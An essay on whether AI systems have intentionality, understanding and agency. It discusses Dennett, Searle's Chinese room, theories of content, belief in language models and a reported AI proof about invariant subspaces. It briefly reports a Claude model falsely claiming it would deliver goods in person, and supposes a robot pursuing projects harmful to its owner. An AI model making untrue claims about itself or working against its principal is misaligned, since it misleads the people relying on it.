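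Dennett (1988) replies in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that human intentionality is derived too. He starts with the coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, and sometimes when they insert a worthless metal disc. Accepting the disc counts as a mistake only because of what the machine's makers and users want it to do.

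Dennett then imagines sending the detector to Panama. American vending machines cannot distinguish US quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both coins from the same stock. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the detector because it can detect quarter-balboas, the same internal state now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

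Philosophers such as Searle and Jerry Fodor can agree with all this, because they think the detector has only derived intentionality. Dennett therefore describes a robot that someone builds to protect her body while she hibernates until the year 2401. The robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and form alliances without her help, and it might come to pursue projects that harm her. On Searle's view, its states would still have only derived intentionality. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes humans as survival machines that natural selection designed for the benefit of their genes. Dennett argues that if being designed for something else's benefit makes the robot's intentionality derived, human intentionality is derived too.

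This is a good argument against denying machines original intentionality merely because someone designed them, but it does not remove the distinction between original and derived intentionality. A map of California depends for its meaning on people who already have thoughts about California, whereas genes, as Dennett recognises, have no thoughts. One could therefore call intentionality original when it does not depend on anyone's interpretation, however it arose, and a machine might then have it.

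The philosopher Fred Dretske took roughly this position. He told Dennett that an artifact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it by learning. Fodor objected that nothing marks the point where learning ends and a state's meaning becomes fixed. This objection is weaker for many language models, because their developers stop adjusting them before release. Dretske still has to explain how learning gives a state one meaning rather than another.

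### Causal links

One answer is that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. On Dretske's account, a state carries information about a property if a law of nature connects the two, so that the state would not occur without the property. A compass carries information about the North Pole but not about polar bears, even if they all live there, because no law of nature makes them live there.

Language models are causally linked to the world through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, from instruments and books. Models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on indirect links, but indirectness alone does not prevent a thought from being about something.

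Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) apply a causal theory of reference to AI systems. They hold that someone whose information about the mathematician Peano is mostly false still refers to whoever is the dominant causal source of that information. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) reports their proposal that a system can likewise denote the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. On this view, a model can refer to things without beliefs or intentions. The purchasing program may have received information about the supplier only in delivery records after its training, so the principle would have to be widened to cover those records.

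*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that words mean something only if the speaker has suitable attitudes, such as the intention to refer to a particular person. These attitudes can be implicit, so the speaker need not be able to describe them. Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that Hilary Putnam, a leading defender of causal theories of reference, required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of thing as others do.

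Even without that requirement, a causal link is not enough. A photocopy of a delivery note is causally linked to the supplier, but nothing in the photocopier thinks about the supplier. Causal theories also have trouble explaining error. If a state occurs only when the supplier is late, it can never wrongly represent the supplier as late. If it sometimes occurs when the supplier is on time, the theory must explain why those cases count as mistakes.

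### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories explain error in terms of function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping it. A heart that stops pumping has therefore malfunctioned, although hearts are not about anything. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a state must have such a function to represent something, because otherwise it could not malfunction and so could not misrepresent. Coelho Mollo and Millière combine this idea with causal links between states and what they represent. Cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. If they fire when no edge is present, they misrepresent the scene.

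Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can do the same for a language model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to be helpful and accurate. Internal states that help it give true answers persist because of the information they carry. For example, if developers rewarded the purchasing program for predicting delivery dates correctly, a state that tracked the supplier's reliability could acquire the function of tracking it. That state would then misrepresent the supplier if it registered a punctual firm as unreliable.

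It is harder to say exactly what training selects a state to track. Dennett discusses a frog that swallows a lead pellet. The signal from its eye is wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means "small dark thing moving". The program's rewards may raise the same problem, because if developers calculate them from recorded delivery dates, the state could be about the deliveries or only about the records. As long as the records are accurate, both interpretations fit the training equally well. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is correct.

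Tyler Burge raises a different objection, that accuracy is not the same as fulfilling a biological function. Accuracy and function can differ in machines too. If an idle production line costs far more than a spare delivery, the program might do its job best by overestimating delays. The state that represents the expected delay would then be inaccurate because training had succeeded. A defender could reply that the state's function is to indicate when to order early, but that changes what the state is supposed to be about.

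Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how a representation connects to things in the world, but maintains that they have not solved the problem. Their conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on their summary, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a heating controller represents temperature in a very limited way, since they state that having representational content does not entail having a mind.

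Giving a model cameras or a body does not automatically solve the problem either. In the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect words with sights and movements far more richly than a model trained on text, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world.

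Their later summary treats newer robot models as a stronger case for content than a language model merely attached to a robot. Developers train systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics on images, the robot's bodily states and its actions together, so training preserves some internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings successfully.

### Role in reasoning

A state might instead get its meaning from its relations to other states. On this view, a state means "late" partly because it leads the program to expect shortages and consider other suppliers. Piantadosi and Hill defend this approach in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They point out that people can think about things that do not exist and often know little about what their words refer to. They argue that language models have a kind of meaning because the relations among their internal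 states approximate those among human concepts.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) found evidence of such similarities. They gave language models a few examples of colour names with their numerical codes and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to one another. They also described simple grids in text and gave examples of directions such as left and north. GPT-3 could work out new directions from these examples, even when they had rotated the grid.

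The rotated grids also show a weakness of the theory. North, east, south and west keep the same relations to one another after a rotation, so those relations alone cannot determine which direction is north. The model needed examples to connect the words with the grid. The 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues more generally that indefinitely many coherent networks of representations are possible, and that something about the world must determine which one is appropriate.

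Suppose two factories use identical programs, and each has a supplier with the same name and the same record of late deliveries. Each program cancels its own supplier's contract. The states that led to the two decisions play the same role in both programs, so role alone doesn't explain why each state is about a different firm. We also need to mention the deliveries that caused it. Role may still help determine how the program represents the firm, for example as a risk to production.

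### Content from experience

Some philosophers think that real content comes only from conscious experience. Searle's version, the connection principle, requires every genuinely mental state to be at least potentially conscious. He argues that thoughts represent things under particular aspects, as when someone thinks of a planet as Hesperus but not as Phosphorus, and that these aspects make sense only in terms of what could be conscious. Other versions of this view, known as phenomenal intentionality, are more modest. Uriah Kriegel, for instance, grounds at least some intentionality in experience.

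If Searle is right, training could not give a language model original intentionality unless the model could also have experiences. The staff would have to settle whether the program could be conscious before saying that any of its states were really about the supplier.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objects that cognitive science studies many mental processes that never become conscious. It is also unclear whether believing that 5 is a prime number feels like anything, though some philosophers argue that it does. The program with two names for one firm raises a further difficulty for Searle's reason, because it can treat the names differently without any apparent need for experience. Searle could reply that the staff are only describing the program as if it represented the firm in two ways, but he would then need a reason for saying so that did not assume his principle.

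Dretske and Michael Tye instead explain consciousness in terms of representation. They hold that conscious experiences are a special kind of representation, so a machine could represent something without being conscious of it, but a machine with the right kind of representations would have experiences.

### What researchers find inside models

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that the behaviour of these models depends partly on the kind of representation-based processing that scientists find in biological cognition, and not only on memorising text and looking up likely continuations. If a model only retrieved stored responses, there would be little reason to think that its states represented the world.

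Researchers can test for this by training a separate program, called a probe, to read information from a model's internal states. Liétard and colleagues (2021) used probes to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. All the models they tested did better than chance. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the internal state and see whether the output changes accordingly.

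According to Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the research, models trained to predict moves in board games can encode the positions on the board in ways that affect their outputs, which is evidence that the models use this information. This would be surprising if they merely memorised sequences, but it is easy to explain if tracking the board helps them find legal moves. It supports the more tentative claim that predicting text can sometimes give a model's internal states content without further training.

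A board game is an unusually favourable case, however, because the sequence of moves determines the position, so a model can reconstruct it without ever seeing a board. Delivery records do not determine what happened at the warehouse, since someone may have entered the wrong date. Intervening on an internal state does not settle what it means either, because changing a state that tracks the records could alter the program's decision just as much as changing one that tracks the deliveries.

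It may also be unclear which part of a system has the content. The purchasing program might combine a language model, a database and a planning component, with the supplier's history in the database and the reasons for cancelling spread over several steps. The program's categories may also differ from human ones. Training might lead it to group suppliers by a mixture of distance, invoice format and season that predicts delays but matches no ordinary concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière take both possibilities seriously. If such a grouping led to the cancellation, "it thought the supplier was unreliable" would be only a rough translation.

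### Whether language models have beliefs

A spreadsheet can represent the supplier as late without believing that it is late. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) denies that a simple question-answering system built on a language model has beliefs in the proper sense, because the system's basic function is to produce likely continuations of text. It allows that asking about beliefs makes more sense for a larger system that contains the model. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that the earlier claim was about how to use the word "belief", which Shanahan considers closely tied to behaviour, and not about the metaphysics of these systems. The word's ordinary uses fit the purchasing program better than a bare model, because the program acts on the information it has.

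In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein find evidence that language models have structured representations of some subjects, but doubt whether these guide behaviour consistently enough to be beliefs. Suppose a program calls a supplier unreliable when one manager asks for a risk report, and reliable when another asks for a list of trusted partners. The program may have no settled view, or it may have one but adapt its answers to the request. Examining its internal states could help to distinguish these explanations, and researchers have far better access to them than to the states of a human brain. Goldstein and Levinstein also leave open whether language models have anything like enduring goals.

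Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions for a belief-like representation in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The representation should be accurate on matters the model is well informed about, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its outputs. If a probe of the model labels both "the supplier was late" and "the supplier was not late" as true, it has not found a belief, however well it does on other sentences. These conditions make the question easier to test, but a theory of content is still needed to explain what makes the representation about the supplier.

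Philosophers also disagree about whether a system needs beliefs or intentions for its words to mean anything. Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that theories of linguistic meaning are a better guide to a model's outputs than theories of mental content. The name in the program's cancellation email could refer to the supplier because people already use it for that firm. This is plausible, but the staff's claim that the program decided against the supplier requires more than a meaningful name, because it concerns what led to the email.

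Henry Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) compares three views on whether users are right to attribute beliefs and desires to language models. On the "mindless machines" view, such attributions are false and inappropriate. Some defenders of this view argue that next-word prediction explains everything a model does. Shevlin replies, much as List does, that a low-level explanation does not rule out a psychological one. But he thinks some mental concepts also depend on the mechanism behind the behavior. For example, some people say they have no mental imagery but can still solve puzzles about rotated objects. We say they solve the puzzles without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery.

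On the "mere roleplay" view, it is useful to talk about a model's beliefs as we talk about a fictional character's, but the model does not really have any. This view explains some strange statements well. When Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending business, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so there is no reason to take this literally. But Shevlin points out that an actor's real beliefs and intentions explain how he plays a role. Someone who denies that the model has real beliefs and intentions must find another way to explain how it keeps up a consistent character while taking in new information and working towards a goal.

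Shevlin finds more promise in treating language models as "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs and desires but perhaps few other mental states. He suggests judging beliefs on several scales, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs, and how much emotion they involve. Human beliefs vary on these scales too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often fail to work out what would follow from this. The purchasing program's assessment of the supplier might respond well to evidence from new deliveries and affect many of its plans, yet involve no emotion.

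This is a sensible way to compare systems that behave flexibly, and it avoids treating every difference from human belief as decisive. But Shevlin sets aside whether language models have content in any demanding sense. If the program's states are not about anything, a high score for responding to evidence would not make them beliefs about the supplier. Accepting Coelho Mollo and Millière's account gives one a reason to think such states can be about something, but accepting Searle's does not.

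### Representing, acting and feeling

A map represents California but does not act. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list helps to explain what else an agent needs. A shopper uses her list to decide what to buy, while a detective who follows her writes down what she puts in her bag. If the bag does not match the shopper's list, she should change what is in the bag, but if it does not match the detective's list, he should correct the list. A map, like the detective's list, should match the world. An agent in List's sense needs representations of this kind and also goals that it tries to make the world match, and it must act on both. The purchasing program's record of late deliveries could be about the supplier even if the program had no power to cancel anything.

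Agency, at least in the most basic sense, may also be possible without states that are about anything. Some philosophers regard a bacterium as an agent, though its states may not represent anything.

The relation between aboutness and consciousness is more disputed. A manager's belief that the supplier is in Leeds is still about the supplier while she is in a dreamless sleep. Some philosophers also think that what pain or depression represents cannot explain how it feels. These examples suggest that aboutness and consciousness are different properties, though Searle could answer that the sleeping manager's belief is still available to consciousness. Someone who rejects the view that all content depends on experience can therefore think that the purchasing program feels nothing and still hold that it represented the supplier and acted on that representation.

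## Understanding and competent performance

A ledger can represent every late delivery, but nobody thinks it understands them. The warehouse manager who said the purchasing program understood the situation meant that it grasped how late parts lead to an idle production line.

Knowing how to do something differs from understanding what words mean or why something is so. A program might understand the words of a supplier's apology, understand why a dock strike delays parts from a factory far inland, or know how to get a discount from a reluctant seller. A gifted negotiator may be unable to say what makes her good at negotiating.

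Understanding why something happened also seems to take more than knowing the reason. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy can repeat this to his teacher, so he knows why the house burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy does not understand why it happened. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, similarly holds that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, not just having one. A machine that prints a correct explanation could be in the boy's position, or could lack even his knowledge of what a house is.

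### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that machines are in the worse position comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle was responding to claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this will say he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed it literally understood the stories.

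Searle tests the claim by imagining that he does the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so to him it is a collection of squiggles.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to send back.
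4. Unknown to him, they call the second batch "a story", the third "questions" and the symbols he sends back "answers". The rules are the program.
5. The rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

Searle still understands no Chinese even though he is running the right program, so running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese. A computer that runs the same program has nothing that he lacks.

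The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of a system that includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know which symbol means "hamburger". He infers that the system does not understand Chinese either, since it is just a part of him.

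This inference is doubtful, because part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Jack Copeland, whose reply appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the catcher's brain solve equations that she may be unable to solve herself. David Cole adds that the people outside could ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would reflect memories and a personality that came from the program, not Searle's own. If anyone in the room understood Chinese, it would therefore be someone other than Searle, and his not knowing Chinese would be irrelevant.

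Searle has a better answer to this than the one about memorising the rules. He says the only reason to suppose that something else in the room understands Chinese is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is the question at issue. This does not show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but it means his critics need some further reason to think that something does.

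Defenders of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, but they argue that a computer in a robot with a camera and arms could learn by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs. He knows none of this, and he learns nothing about what the symbols mean. But this again shows only that Searle does not understand. The robot's symbols now have causal links to hamburgers, and on many theories of content such links are part of what makes a symbol about something.

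Searle concludes that nothing could understand solely because it runs the right program, a narrower claim than people often suppose. His argument assumes that the room performs perfectly, so it cannot show that computers will perform badly. He has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He also holds that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

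Searle later described the conclusion of his Chinese room argument as being about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this. Someone who rejects his link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program understands Chinese without feeling anything, or that a robot has the consciousness of a dog but understands no language.

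### Competence without comprehension

Alan Turing described a forerunner of Searle's room in 1948. It was a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for choosing chess moves that a person could carry out by hand. The person would not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the paper were chess moves.

Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he applies the phrase to natural selection, which produces well-designed animals without understanding anything, and to computers, which can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Searle could agree with all of that, but he and Dennett disagree about where comprehension comes from. Searle thinks that no amount of rule-following is enough for comprehension, whereas Dennett thinks that comprehension consists of competences and comes in degrees. On Dennett's view,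 someone who carried out Turing's instructions would gradually come to understand chess as she learned to do more, such as explain a move, spot a mistake in the instructions or teach a beginner, and there need be no particular moment at which she began to understand it.

That leaves open which competences matter, since a pocket calculator has plenty of competence and hardly any comprehension.

### What it takes to grasp something

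On one family of accounts, including those of Alison Hills and Henk de Regt, people who understand something can deal with new cases and say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands the house fire can say whether it would have started if the power had been off, which the boy cannot do. *Explicating objectual understanding* takes a related view of understanding whole subjects, on which grasping a theory means being able to use it. These accounts make understanding a matter of degree, as it seems to be. An electrician, for example, can answer more questions about what would have happened than the father can.

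Block's conversation machine is a problem for this approach, as it is for Dennett's, because its programmers could have stored the answers to the "what if" questions too.

Other philosophers start with what produces the answers. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, traces the idea to the Greek word *episteme*, which on some readings means seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related. Someone who understands the fire has a mental model connecting current, heat and dry timber, and she uses it to work out what would have happened with the power off. Her answers are then evidence of understanding, just as a successful explanation might be evidence of agency. On this view, the table machine does not understand the fire because it has no such model behind its answers.

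On a third view, grasping depends on conscious experience. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, considers someone who sees no colours. She may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, because everyone says so, without grasping that they are. Bourget argues that conscious experience explains the difference between believing and grasping better than the inferences a person can draw do. His view does not depend on the feeling of having understood, which can mislead.

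The tomato example is less decisive than it looks, because the woman who has no experience of red also cannot pick out red things by sight. Strevens holds that someone grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it, which would explain the example without mentioning experience. His view suggests that a camera-guided machine that sorted tomatoes perfectly by colour but felt nothing would have at least part of what grasping redness takes, while Bourget's suggests that it would not.

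Defenders of the felt view can also point to language. If two people hear the same Finnish sentence and only one of them speaks Finnish, the sentence seems different to her, apparently because she understands it. Sceptics reply that the difference may only be in what she hears, with pauses between the words where the other listener hears a continuous stream.

### The dispute over language models

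In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

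Searle supposes that his room always gives good answers, so no performance by a machine could count against his argument. Bender and Koller's argument is open to evidence, because they predicted that the octopus would be unable to give sensible advice about situations that nobody had described in the text it learned from. Language models now give such advice. A defender can reply that the models' training text contained much more about bears and sticks than would pass along the octopus's cable. But that would mean the octopus fails because it has seen too little text, rather than because it learns from text alone.

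In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reported a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing. Of these, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could one day understand language in some nontrivial sense. An even split among experts who know the same systems suggests that they disagree partly about what understanding is.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look inside the models for signs of understanding. They take understanding to be the grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a rule that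 unifies them.

Their main example of the first level comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at the company found a pattern of internal activity, or "feature", that appeared whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, whether in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in other languages or in pictures. It was strongest only for that bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influences what the model writes and is not a mere by-product.

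For the third level, Beckmann and Queloz cite "grokking", in which a network seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to get new examples right. Its internal workings usually become simpler as this happens. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and worked out what it had learned. Roughly, it treated numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation.

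These findings count against the idea that language models are only enormous versions of Block's table. A table doesn't get simpler as it improves, and it has no single entry that stands for a bridge under every description. The findings are weaker evidence that a model understands any particular thing it writes. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the sophisticated mechanisms work alongside crude ones, such as memorised passages and shallow rules of thumb. A model could therefore answer one question about bridges by using a rich network of connections and the next by repeating a memorised sentence. They also note that researchers still dispute how reliably the main tool for finding features identifies those a model actually uses.

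Searle would not accept any of this as evidence of understanding, because features and circles are still part of a program. But for someone who thinks understanding means grasping connections, the useful question is which mechanism produced a given answer.

### A five-page proof

A recent piece of mathematics shows how much the choice of account matters. When a globe spins, every point on the line through its poles stays on that line. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace of the rotation. In complex spaces of finite dimension (above one), every linear rule for moving points has one. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. Suppose a rule, or operator, never stretches anything by more than some fixed factor. Must it map some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero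 point and the whole space? ("Closed" means that the subspace includes every point that its members approach.)

The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but withdrew their paper after a gap was found. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, which proves that the answer is no. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. The paper builds an operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, and shows that an invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction.

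Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. Lean is an example of competence without comprehension. It checks the form of the steps without any grasp of what the terms mean, much as Searle followed his rules. Passing this check shows that the theorem is proved, but not that whoever wrote the proof understood it. Someone who knows what the terms mean still has to check that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind, because Lean can't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) made this comparison and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. It also rebuilt the proof, which passed three separate checkers.

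If understanding is the ability to handle new cases, the way Claude found the proof is evidence that it understood. On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is invariant if the operator maps it into itself, and hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with that operator also maps it into itself (two operators commute if the order in which they are applied makes no difference). OpenAI's construction separates its building blocks with projections that commute with the operator. These projections help rule out hyperinvariant subspaces, but each one projects onto an invariant subspace, so the same method could never rule out invariant subspaces. Claude instead linked copies of a block through small disturbances.

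Claude changed the feature of the method that was the obstacle. A mathematician who did this would probably have seen why the old method had to fail. Trial and error could have led to the same change, so it would help to know what else Claude tried during those nine days.

One could also question Claude directly, for example by asking what would happen if the subspace did not have to be closed. The theorem would then be false. If we take any nonzero point, apply the operator to it repeatedly, and collect all the finite combinations of the results, the operator maps this collection into itself, and the collection is too small to fill the space. A system that had only stumbled on a string that Lean accepts could not be expected to see this. If Claude could answer a range of such questions, including some that nobody had discussed in print, it would understand the proof to a considerable degree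 on this account.

If understanding is having the right connections in mind, the model's answers would be good but indirect evidence of it. Researchers would want to check whether the model has a feature for, say, commuting operators, whether that feature responds to the idea in different notations, and whether changing the feature changes the model's argument as a mathematician would expect.

On Bourget's view, the proof settles very little about whether Claude understood the mathematics. If Claude has no experiences, it grasped nothing, however good its answers are, and five pages of operator theory are not evidence of experience. Searle would say that running a program could not by itself have made the model understand a word of the paper. But his example of the man in the room is less compelling for operator theory than it was for hamburgers. The man seems to lack the acquaintance with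 hamburgers that everyone outside has, but nobody has seen or tasted an infinite-dimensional space. People learn what the term means largely from definitions and by working out what follows from them.

Some mathematicians object that proofs by AI do not help people understand, which is a different complaint. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share a proof, follow it and gain insight from it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". The complaint may hold for other proofs, but people have been able to follow this one, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of it for human readers. Whether a proof helps its readers understand is also a separate question from whether its author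 understood it, since a textbook can help a student understand a subject without understanding anything itself.

### When people say that someone understands

We cannot tell from philosophers' accounts what the warehouse manager had in mind. *Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) tested when ordinary people say that someone understands why something is so, and when they say only that he knows why. Pritchard's example suggests that people require a deeper explanation for understanding why than for knowing why.

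In the first experiment, participants read about Richard, who has learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but cannot answer any follow-up questions. They agreed more readily that he knows why the orbit has these oddities than that he understands why. When Richard had never heard of the connection, they denied both about equally. In the second experiment, 99 people followed a student named Edward as he learned over several days why the dinosaurs died out. They rated both his knowledge and his understanding higher after each lesson. Once he had learned that an asteroid was responsible, they rated his understanding slightly lower than his knowledge, even after he could explain the complete mechanism.

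The other two experiments examined what such judgements are for. Participants read about eight people who accidentally make an "X" appear on a computer screen. The eight ranged from someone who knows almost nothing about computers to the world's leading expert. In the third experiment, 65 participants also rated whether each person would be good to consult about a technical problem with a computer. These ratings correlated more strongly with judgements of understanding (.74 on average) than with judgements of knowledge (.68). There was no such difference when the question was only how to make an "X" appear. The pattern was the same in the fourth experiment, with 47 participants, where the correlations for dealing with computer problems were .72 and .62.

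Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that people use "understands" partly to identify experts. The correlations fit this conclusion but cannot show that identifying experts is the word's purpose. All of the ratings rise with expertise, so high correlations are expected, and the evidence is in the modest differences between them. In most experiments the researchers excluded more than half as many people as they kept, and in two they excluded more than they kept. They excluded some of these people for wrong answers about the stories, so the results describe fairly careful readers.

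Every character in these experiments was human. If people apply the same standard to machines, they should say that the purchasing program understands the delays when it can answer follow-up questions about them, and they should want its advice about other suppliers. But they might demand more of a machine, because they expect a program to produce fluent explanations whether or not it understands them. A human who can explain the dinosaurs' extinction in detail has almost certainly learned how it happened, but people may not assume the same of a chatbot.

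There is only limited, indirect evidence on whether good explanations make a machine seem more like an agent. Participants in Jacobs and colleagues' study saw more agency in ChatGPT after reading its replies, but the study did not compare good explanations with bad ones. Chen and colleagues' participants credited language models with reasoning but mostly not with intentions, so people can evidently think highly of a system's intellect without believing that it acts for its own reasons.

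An experiment could have the purchasing program explain the cancellation either in one sentence or in depth, with answers to follow-up questions. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, distinguish explaining a thing by its parts and causes from explaining it by its functions and goals. If the deeper explanation also included more about the program's goals, participants might attribute more agency to the program for that reason, however well it explained the delays. Both explanations should therefore mention the same goal and differ only in how much detail they give about ports, stocks and production schedules.

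Participants could then say whether the program understood the delays, whether they would consult it about another supplier, and whether it decided to cancel. If people judge understanding mainly to pick out advisers, the deeper explanation should affect the first two answers more than the third. The staff might come to rely on the program's advice about every supplier and still say that they themselves decided to drop one.

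## What makes an output a decision

The staff decide when the purchasing program only advises them. If the program sends the cancellation itself, the contract ends without anyone else choosing to end it, but it does not follow that the program chose to. Philosophers of action have mostly worked on the human version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise it.

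### Acting for a reason

Most later philosophers start from Anscombe and Donald Davidson's view that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose the purchasing program sends an email, which cancels the contract, which bankrupts the supplier. On their view, "sending an email", "cancelling the contract" and "bankrupting the supplier" can all describe one event. If the program meant to cancel the contract, bankrupting the supplier is also something it did, though not on purpose.

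Davidson adds that the agent's reasons must cause the event. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for only one of them. Davidson thinks that desire was his reason because it caused him to go. The purchasing program might also have had two grounds for dropping the supplier, late deliveries and high prices. On Davidson's theory, it acted on the late deliveries only if its record of them caused the cancellation.

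For Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. In her example, a man moves his arms up and down to work a pump, and he works the pump to send poisoned water to a house and kill the people inside. If he were asked why he was pumping water and sincerely answered that he was not aware of doing so, he would not be pumping it intentionally. Anscombe also thinks that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. A program built on a language model can answer "Why did you cancel?" fluently, but it might work out the answer afterwards from a log that anyone could read. It would meet Anscombe's condition only if its grasp of what it was doing shaped the cancellation as it happened.

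Both accounts require states with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the right kind of beliefs and desires, so he denied that other animals have them. Language models produce language, but whether they have the linguistic competence he had in mind depends partly on whether their states are about anything.

### Deviant causes

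Reasons can cause a movement that is not an action. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do it on purpose. In another case, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun on purpose, yet it seems wrong to say he killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains.

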